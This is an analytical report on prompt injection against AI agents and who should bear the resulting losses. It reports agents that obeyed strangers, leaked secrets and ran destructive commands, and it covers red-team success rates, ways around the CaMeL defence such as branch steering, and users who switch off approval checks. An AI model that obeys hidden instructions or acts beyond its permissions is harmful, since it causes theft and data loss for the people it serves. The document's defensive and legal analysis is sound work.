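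In coding, attacks succeeded far more often after Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade. The July version had succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. In September, the stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With incoming material filtered, it succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, but still at least once in every scenario. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test, which now passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, as the product does. But when Gray Swan ran the weaker attacker on the changed test, it succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, so the change can hardly explain most of the rise. The stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself, not only against Opus 4.8.

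Anthropic describes this as a "highly permissive threat model". Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while a criminal usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every failure. These differences are a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But a criminal can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on it in private, and the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed against one model worked on others without further practice.

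Fable 5.1's results give some reason to hope that a model can resist even a stronger attacker. In the harder test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. However, a filter had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 may have received the milder attacks, and the comparison may overstate its resistance.

### What a small rate means at scale

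A success rate usually describes one attempt, and a criminal can make many. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who sends 200 hostile invoices to one company has a 63% chance of hijacking its agent at least once.

The formula tends to overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed, because successes cluster in the weaker scenarios, as they did in the coding tests of Fable 5.1. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where one attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, the formula predicts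 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Still, VentureBeat reports that attackers had broken Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on.

A provider with millions of users faces a different calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that people run 10 million agent sessions a day, that one session in 10,000 meets an attack, and that 0.5% of attacks succeed:

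10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 = 5 hijacks a day

The provider could expect about 1,800 hijacks a year, or $73 million in losses if each costs $40,000. The risk looks negligible for an individual user, since someone who ran one session a day could expect to wait about 5,500 years for a hijack. The average number of hijacks is the same even if attacks do not succeed or fail independently, but the hijacks may then come in clusters. If the 1,000 daily attacks all used the same text, the provider might go months without a hijack and then have hundreds in a day.

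Both small numbers in this calculation, the success rate and the share of sessions that meet an attack, could also grow. If the success rate rose to the 18.21% that the stronger Shade achieved against Opus 5 with its filter on, there would be about 180 hijacks a day. The share of sessions that meet an attack depends on whether attacking is profitable. At a success rate of 0.5%, a hostile invoice for $40,000 is worth an average of $200 to its sender. If an email costs one cent, sending more remains profitable until the success rate falls below one in four million. This leaves out the cost of false accounts and moving the money, and many emails will never reach an agent. Even so, the success rate may have to fall far below what a careful buyer would accept before it discourages criminals.

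### Attacks and losses outside the laboratory

Evidence of actual harm is much more limited than evidence from tests. Neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak is known to have harmed anyone, and injections that spread between agents have yet to cause a major loss. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. That ranking does not measure how many people have been harmed.

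There are at least two possible explanations for why no large toll has been documented. Criminals may not yet target agents because ordinary fraud against people still works, or victims may not recognise that they were attacked because their logs look normal. The EU's new reporting duty should help to distinguish between the two, but ENISA's first report on trends may be nearly two years away. For now, the documented harm is too limited to be a reason for a ban, but that doesn't prove that agents are safe.

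### Measurements that would settle the question

Developers already hold some of the missing data. Anthropic filters incoming material in many of its products, so it could publish how many suspected attacks the filter finds per million sessions. Staff could check a sample of these to correct for false alarms, and plant test attacks to estimate how many real ones the filter misses. Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would help replace the invented "one in 10,000" with an estimate, although criminals could quickly change the actual rate.

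Outside testers would also have to attack finished products with every safeguard on, be free to adapt their attacks, and report how much money and expert time each success took. An attack that took $100,000 to develop would lose money on a single $40,000 theft, but it would be a good investment against a thousand companies if it kept working until the vendor repaired the flaw. Testers should therefore repeat successful attacks on other customers' settings and record how long the repair takes. They should also retest the same product months later with better attackers, since the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the coding tests rose from 0.56% to 90.93% within two months.

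Researchers need different evidence to assess the impossibility argument. They need to know how often agents have to act on claims that nothing can verify. They could take a month of a company's invoices and count those that the agent could not check against an order, a known account or a phone call. If there are very few, staff can decide them and the company loses little of the agent's benefit. But an assistant that answers strangers' email may face such claims in every other message.

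## Whether limiting permissions works and what it costs

Although a company cannot control how often hidden text fools a model, it can limit what the agent can do afterwards. All five responses to prompt injection depend partly on how well such limits work. If a limit would have prevented the $40,000 loss at a tolerable cost, a firm that left it out was probably negligent, a legislature can reasonably require it, and an insurer can charge less when it is in place. A strictly liable maker will add it without being told to, and a buyer can check for it before choosing an agent. If every effective limit makes agents useless, the only options are to accept the losses or give up the agents.

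### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts inbox, look up orders and request payments, but not to read the rest of the company's email or edit the supplier list. If it can pay only the accounts on that list, it can't send money to the stranger.

Limits on payees and amounts are not always enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may allow payments of that amount to that vendor, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its current task and using short-lived credentials. It also recommends putting controls as close as possible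 to what they protect. A payment limit belongs in the payment system, where it still applies after an attacker has manipulated the model's output.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted use of the command line on isolated machines, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret but did not reliably delete the secret. Some attacks failed. The study had no comparison group of agents with narrower access, so it does not show how much harm least privilege would have prevented.

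David C recommends a stricter rule, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would stop the invoice agent from paying the thief, but also from paying honest suppliers, whose invoices come from outside too. The company would therefore need a separate program that never reads the PDF and pays only when the invoice number and amount match an order. The rule interferes much less with an agent that works mainly with text written by the company's own staff.

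### Avoiding dangerous combinations

Powers that are safe for an agent to have individually may be dangerous in combination. In June 2025, Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally. Hidden text can make an agent with all three collect secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, but it might not prevent the $40,000 payment, because the attacker doesn't need any secrets for that.

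Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers payments as well, because it counts access to sensitive systems alongside private data, and counts making changes alongside sending messages. Meta shows three ways to fix an email assistant that has all three abilities. Each has an equivalent for the invoice agent:

- The agent could read only messages from known suppliers. This would keep out the stranger, but not a thief who had taken over a supplier's mailbox.
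- It could lose its access to the bank account and the company's files, in which case it could no longer pay anyone.
- It could pay only listed accounts, or wait for a person to approve anything else. This option keeps most of the agent's usefulness.

Meta also lets an agent change its combination of abilities during a task. For example, an agent could research a new supplier on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's files. Meta accepts that some valuable uses will not fit the rule, such as background work that nobody is there to approve.

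### Sandboxes and spending caps

A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from other files, machines and networks. It suits a coding agent that can work on a copy of the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox could protect the company's other files from a hijacked invoice agent, but it could not make the payments safe, because a payment has to leave the sandbox to take effect.

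A spending cap is better suited to payments. Suppose nine in ten of the company's bills are for $2,000 or less. If staff have to approve anything larger, the agent still pays 90% of the bills alone, and the $40,000 payment waits for a person. A thief who learned of the limit could send 20 invoices for $2,000 each, so the company also needs a daily cap. Once the agent reaches that cap, honest bills have to wait too.

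### What people do when asked to approve

Most of these methods send the difficult cases to a person. The best data on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

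Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Even so, the decline is what one would expect if people approve out of habit.

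These results could change the negligence calculation in the earlier example, where confirming payments was worth its $40,000 annual cost because employees stopped 80% of hijackings. If they stopped only 13.6%, confirmation would prevent only $8,160 in losses a year, and a company could reasonably leave it out. Accounts staff may be more careful than the testers were, but a court should not assume that an approval button works.

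How a product asks for approval probably makes a large difference. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual commands. A company can make requests rarer and more informative. If it pays 50 bills a day, one in 100 involves a new account, and only those need approval, staff see one request every two days. OpenAI advises showing reviewers what an action will do and where its effects will go. "Approve payment to Acme?" would conceal the fraud, whereas a notice that Acme's account number changed today because of an email would expose it. The employee can then check by phoning Acme on a number already on file, so that the answer comes from a source the attacker does not control.

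Anthropic has replaced most routine approvals with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so hidden text in an invoice cannot reach it directly. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

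The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier test, it caught 83% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. On this evidence, an automated reviewer is safer than a tired person clicking "approve". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review, warns against relying on a reviewing model alone to stop anything that must never happen automatically, so the phone call before a payment to a new account is still worth keeping.

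### Separating planning from reading

The methods so far limit what a fooled agent can do. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

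In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. A simple agent would read every file itself, and one file could contain hidden instructions to send the others to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice. Similarly, a model that reads bills for the payments agent could be limited to returning an invoice number and an amount, with ordinary software rejecting anything that is not a number.

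In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed a more flexible version with two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. This stops hidden text from adding steps to the plan, but the quarantined model can still return a false value, such as the thief's account number. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this weakness by tracking where each value came from.

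Suppose an employee asks an agent built this way to pay Acme's latest invoice. The privileged model sees only that request and a description of the available tools. Before anything opens the invoice, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
invoice = read_latest_email("Acme")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
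```

Ordinary software then runs the program one line at a time. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the account number carries a label showing that it came from an email. Before the payment goes out, the software applies a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the action. If the policy permits payments only to accounts from the supplier list, it refuses this one, however convincing the hidden text was.

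The fixed plan guarantees that hidden text cannot make this agent forward the company's inbox, because the program contains no such step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack to estimate how much protection the plan provides on its own. They found that in 97 of them the attack required an action that an honest plan would not contain. The attacks in the other 47 could work within an honest plan, so stopping them depends on the labels and policies.

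The labels do not show whether a value is true. The amount also comes from the email, and if the policy blocked every value from an email, the agent could never pay a bill. Someone has to decide which uses are acceptable and keep the policies up to date. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, praised the design but was nervous about this burden because he still finds such policies hard to think through after two decades of work in application security.

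### What CaMeL costs

Much of the evidence on how limiting permissions affects an agent's ability to complete tasks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all of them, without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. Its policies blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks. Many other failures came from poor plans, which a stronger model might have avoided. The researchers did not run the same model without CaMeL, so it is uncertain how much CaMeL itself reduced the number of tasks completed.

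Garby and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the 16 banking tasks, which they ran three times with each of two models. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the runs with its policies switched off and 37.5% with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the policies seem to have reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half.

Fixing the plan in advance can by itself lower an agent's success rate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL without policies in teams of agents that answered questions about industrial equipment. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

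This is a greater problem for agents that operate a computer screen, because the planner has to prepare for pages and pop-ups it cannot see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The resulting plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The best result with this protection was 57% of the performance leading models achieve without it, although some small models improved.

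Newer designs recover part of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can allow, in advance, a specific use of a piece of untrusted data, such as setting the amount of a payment. The agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its security depends on the planner making few such exceptions, and making them before it reads anything hostile.

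### Gaps in the protection

Researchers have also found ways around CaMeL. Garby and colleagues showed that its labels can miss information that passes indirectly. If a program changes a value only when the bank balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL does not label that value as secret. In another test, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used. With CaMeL's policies off, attacks succeeded in two runs of that task.

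Using CaMeL on each agent can still leave a team of agents exposed. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A second agent fetched the data, which contained hidden instructions, and the coordinator passed the summary to a third agent that sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL, but the third treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions. On an adapted version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix.

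Most of these gaps are faults in ordinary software, which engineers can repair once they find them. But an agent that operates a screen has a weakness that is harder to remove. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices will click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", because the attacker chooses among paths already in the plan. They expect defences against it to reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety.

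### Lies within the limits

An attacker can also do harm without making the agent exceed its permissions. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could bill the company for paper it never delivered, and the agent would pay. Similarly, in the two attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the request in the file. The agent could have avoided the loss only by refusing to act on any such file or by recognising the request as suspicious.

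Companies already guard against false bills from real suppliers by matching each bill with an order and a delivery record. The same check works for an agent. The limit also gives the company a better chance of recovering its money, because it would be pursuing a listed supplier with a name and an address rather than an anonymous thief.

### Agents with no fixed task

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and their designs prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. An assistant told to "deal with my email" cannot plan all its steps in advance, because they depend on what is in the emails. Narrowing its permissions could prevent it from doing the work it was bought to do.

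The objection is much weaker for agents with one job. Guda and colleagues report that the identity-checking system they described resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. The system's model saw only selected fields from each document. They did not compare it with an unrestricted agent, but it was evidently still useful with these restrictions. A general assistant can also be given different permissions for each task. A court could therefore expect strict limits on a payments agent without expecting the same limits on a general assistant, though the assistant's maker would still have to explain why it had access to a bank account.

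### Users who remove the limits

Users often loosen restrictions that interrupt them. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can also push staff towards tools their employer supervises less.

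Makers can reduce the interruptions, as Anthropic did, and restrict how far users can loosen the rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules while it is on, and a company's administrators can disable or enforce particular modes. OpenAI recommends temporary permissions over permanent ones. Consumers have no administrator, so the maker's default settings matter more for them. Anthropic's figures also show that a maker can measure how many users remove a safeguard, so it would be hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen this.

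### Checking whether a limit exists

A court, auditor or insurer can verify many of these measures by examining settings and records. For each action, OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and to what destination, who approved it and what changed. An auditor could use these records to check whether the company had followed its own limits.

Nikolaou and colleagues built a program that checks a CaMeL plan before it runs. It maps every path through the plan and tests whether any path breaks a rule, such as a ban on isolating a computer from the network before a person has approved it. In one test, the program caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would forbid paying a new account until someone had confirmed it.

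The table lists each measure with the harm it prevents, its main cost and a practical way to check it.

| Measure | Harm it prevents | Main cost | How a court, auditor or insurer could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use of files, accounts and tools outside the task | Setting up access for each task | Compare the agent's credentials with its assigned work |
| Privileges drop to the author's | Staff-only actions triggered by a stranger's text | A separate program has to make the payments | Send an outside email, then see whether the agent can still pay |
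| No more than two of Meta's three abilities | Theft of data or money by an unsupervised agent | One ability lost, or a person needed | List what the agent can read, reach and change in one session |
| Sandbox | Damage to other files and machines | Configuration; little use when the task needs outside access | Try to reach a forbidden file or website from inside |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Delay for large bills, or once the daily total is reached | Request a test payment above the cap |
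| Phone call before paying a new account | Payments redirected to a thief | Staff time and slower payments | Match call records to changes in the supplier list |
| Routine approval clicks | Some obvious mistakes | Interruptions, and attention that fades | Insert harmless fake requests and count the refusals |
| Automated reviewer | Many dangerous actions, without a guarantee | Computing costs and some wrongly blocked actions | Commission adaptive attacks and measure both kinds of error |
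| Plan fixed before reading, with labelled data | Extra steps, and forbidden uses of strangers' data | Fewer completed tasks, and policies to maintain | Read the policies and test stored plans against them |

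## Who should bear losses from deception that cannot be stopped

Even sensible limits on an agent's permissions let some attacks through, and someone other than the attacker usually bears the loss. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should make the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies use the same invoice agent and that thieves hijack it at ten of them each year, stealing $40,000 each time. The companies, their bank and the agent's maker each have a way to halve the $400,000 annual loss. The companies could phone their suppliers for a total of $200,000, which is as much as the calls would save. Their bank could review payments to new accounts for $80,000, a net saving of $120,000. The maker could build in a check of account names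 for $50,000, a net saving of $150,000. On these figures, the maker should bear the loss because its check has the largest net saving.

Even with the maker's check, thieves would still take $200,000 a year. If nobody can prevent these losses at a reasonable cost, they should fall on whoever can absorb them most easily. A $40,000 loss could ruin a small company, but a bank can spread it over a million customers. The party best able to prevent losses may also be the least able to absorb them, as when the agent's maker is a start-up with good engineers but little money.

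Payment fraud is the closest test of this argument. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, and banks cannot stop every customer from being deceived. Lawmakers have still set rules for who pays, and those rules differ for American consumers, American businesses and British consumers.

### Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E divides the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer out of a personal account between the customer and the bank. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that the customer's share depends on how quickly she reports a lost or stolen card. If she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, she owes at most $50. If she takes longer, her share can rise to $500. She can owe an unlimited amount for thefts that happen more than 60 days after the bank sent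 a statement showing the first one, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented them.

Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer's carelessness does not increase what she owes for an unauthorised transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* says this is true even if she wrote her PIN on the card, and that no contract can waive her rights. Customers bear enough of the loss to have a reason to check their statements, while banks, which choose the login methods and monitor for fraud, bear most of it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) credits these rules with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

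Regulation E covers a customer when a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password, because the fraudster then makes the transfer. It generally does not help her when he persuades her to send the money herself.

### *Patco* and *Choice Escrow*

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, governs business transfers. The bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, but it can shift the loss to the customer by showing that it acted in good faith and followed an agreed security procedure that was "commercially reasonable" for that customer. The customer can then shift the loss back only by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, systems or information. According to the official comments, whose reasoning is close to Calabresi's, banks have to offer reasonable procedures because they generally decide which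 ones are available and can best judge how well they work.

*Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (1st Cir. 2012) concerned a theft from a small building company in Maine. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to withdraw $588,851 from the company's account. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, but Patco still lost $345,444. The bank's software had given the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, when Patco's usual payments scored between 10 and 214, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or phoned the company. The bank had also begun asking the security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. The court held that these failures together made the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. It sent the case back to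 the lower court and left open what duties Patco had.

In 2010, thieves used a stolen login to wire $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm that held money for property sales (Krebs on Security, 2014). Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", under which two people with separate passwords must approve each transfer. ALTA's *Court Rules Against Title Company in Cyber Crime Case* (2013) reports that Choice declined twice because it preferred convenience and the employee who handled transfers was alone in the office. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit found the bank's procedures commercially reasonable and left the loss with Choice. According to LexBlog's *Court rejects transactional analysis as requirement for commercially reasonable security procedure* (2014), the court did not require the bank to examine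 each transfer for signs of fraud.

In both cases, the loss fell on a party that had passed up an available safeguard. But the rule is slow to apply. Patco's appeal ended three years after the theft without a final answer, and Choice's ended after four years, with the company possibly owing the bank's legal fees.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay many customers who were deceived into sending money themselves, known as authorised push payment fraud. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five business days, and the firm that held the thief's account then owes it half. Repayment is limited to £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who were not cautious enough, unless vulnerability made the scam harder for them to avoid. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses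 and charities, but not international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compared the first year under the rule with April to December 2023.

| | 2023 | First year under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
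| Share of losses that firms reimbursed | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for seasonal changes, Frontier Economics estimated that scam losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The 65% includes scams outside the rule. For claims the rule covers, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months.

Frontier Economics could not say how much of the fall the rule had caused, because the rule applied to all firms at once. But the pattern across firms suggests that it mattered. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money as a share of incoming payments cut that share by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest shares cut it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some were catching up on basic controls. But interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect.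 One firm said that its new exposure had led to a review by the chief executive, new fraud-detection models and a system for holding risky payments, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

In October 2023, the regulator also began publishing fraud and reimbursement figures for each large banking group. Frontier Economics found that firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and found no clear evidence that the worst performers lost more customers. This gives some reason to doubt that publishing attack rates would make agents safer.

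There is no evidence yet that reimbursement has made customers careless, although its opponents often warn that it will. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, though they complained that the standard was hard to apply. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, so most could not have become less careful because of it. Companies that buy agents might respond differently, because they are more likely to read the terms.

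The net benefit is also uncertain. Fraud prevention and claims handling cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves £17 million to £29 million of the £73 million. Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, and if scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

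### Whether a hijacked agent's payment is authorised

Suppose a shopper connects an agent to her bank account and asks it to buy running shoes for up to $150. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $600 to a thief. If the thief had broken into her account himself, Regulation E would limit her loss to $50 if she reported it promptly. When her agent sends the money, she might lose all $600.

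The reason is an exception for customers who give someone else access to their account. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, treats it as largely settled that when a consumer gives an agent her credentials, the law presumes she authorised its payments, even those she did not intend. She can end that authority by notifying the bank, but only for future payments. JPMorgan Chase's October warning to customers who share their login details suggests that banks will take the same view.

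That reading is less certain when a thief controls the agent. In a CFPB example, a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet to send money. The transfer counts as unauthorised even though she put her card details into the wallet herself. The shopper could argue that a hijacked agent is much like this case. Her bank would reply that nobody broke into anything and that the agent made the payment with access she had given it. The Consumer Bankers Association regards compromised agents as an open question, and wrote in January that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments.

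A credit card might not solve her problem. Federal law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the main card networks voluntarily reduce it to zero, but a bank could still argue that she had authorised the agent to use the card. An agent looking for lower fees might also pay in cryptocurrency, where these protections may not apply.

The invoice company cannot use Regulation E because its account is not personal. Under Article 4A, its bank would probably win, because a security procedure checks that an order comes from the customer, and this order came from the company's own agent. The bank also had less reason for suspicion than in *Patco*, where the thieves used an unfamiliar device and sent unusually large sums. Here the amount, date and computer were normal, and only the recipient's account was new. The company's best argument would be that a reasonable procedure includes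 a check on new recipient accounts. If it had declined that check so the agent could work unattended, it would be in the same position as Choice Escrow.

British law has a different gap. Payment firms generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, and the reimbursement rule covers people who were deceived into authorising a payment. A hijacked agent's payment might fit neither description. The reimbursement rule would cover a very small business, and $40,000 is well below the cap. But because the stranger deceived the agent, the bank could argue that the owner had authorised the agent and had not been tricked herself. It would be odd to refund people who are deceived directly but not people whose agents are manipulated into paying.

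### What regulators and payment schemes said in 2026

British officials have recognised the problem but not settled it. In March the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete commitment on the subject so far. In July the UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* asked whether the law on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should change. The same month, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey noted that a principal is typically responsible for an agent that stays within its remit. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that this principle is difficult to apply in practice, because nobody can allocate the loss before working out whether the AI agent exceeded its authority.

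Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could split authorisation into stages, starting with what the user allowed the agent to do and later examining the particular payment. A spending limit does not settle whether the user wanted a payment. If a user lets her agent spend £100 a month, hidden text could make it send £60 to a thief without exceeding that limit.

Payment companies are working mainly on identifying agents and recording what users want. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four other major standards (x402, AP2, ACP and MPP), each handling a different layer of a payment. In AP2, which Google announced in 2025, users digitally sign a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy.

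Confirming an agent's identity does not stop a hijacking, because a hijacked agent is still the genuine agent. A signed mandate is more useful. If the shopper's mandate allows only shoes costing up to $150, the $600 payment clearly exceeds it. A mandate to "pay our suppliers' invoices" would help the invoice company less, because the thief's payment looks like an invoice payment.

Many retailers are also unsure who would be liable for agents' purchases. In a survey of 100 senior people at British online retailers, only 41% were highly confident. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports that 24% said liability for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent would depend on the circumstances.

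### What carries over to agents

The British results suggest that firms invest more in prevention when they have to pay for losses. The change was clearest among firms that held thieves' accounts, which had rarely paid anything before. Making these firms pay would work just as well for agents, because a thief needs somewhere to receive the money whether he deceives a person or a program. Extending reimbursement to losses caused by hijacked agents would give the firms the same reason to find and close such accounts.

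A sending bank is less able to stop a scam payment when an agent makes it than when a customer does. The bank can phone a customer who is about to pay a scammer and try to talk her out of it, but phoning an agent's owner defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Agents also make rapid series of payments that would look like fraud if a person made them. Freshfields (2026) therefore suggests giving banks more context, such as the user's original instruction and the agent's transaction history.

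No single firm now has all this information. The two banks in a British transfer can see both ends of the payment, but not the web page or invoice that misled an agent. The agent's maker may have a copy of the page but know nothing about the account that received the money. More firms can also be involved, as when a shopper's agent deals with a shop's agent and several vendors supply the parts. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a law firm's warning that such chains make responsibility much harder to assign. Even British banks, which share a payment system, struggle to exchange fraud data in real time.

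A rule that charged only banks would also leave out the firms that design agents, even though those firms, unlike banks, can change how an agent reads an email. Critics of the British rule similarly complain that online platforms and telecoms companies, where much of the fraud begins, do not share the cost of reimbursement.

Lawmakers could adapt Article 4A to cover the makers of AI agents. A maker would bear the loss from a hijacking unless it proved that it had offered safeguards suited to the customer's payments, and a company that knowingly refused them would bear the loss itself. Unlike an ordinary negligence claim, the rule would put the burden of proof on the maker, and it could expressly cover lost money. If contracts could not override the rule, as they generally cannot override Article 4A, a maker could not limit its liability to a year's fees. To avoid the delays in *Patco* and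 *Choice Escrow*, the bank or maker could repay small losses within days and argue about responsibility afterwards.

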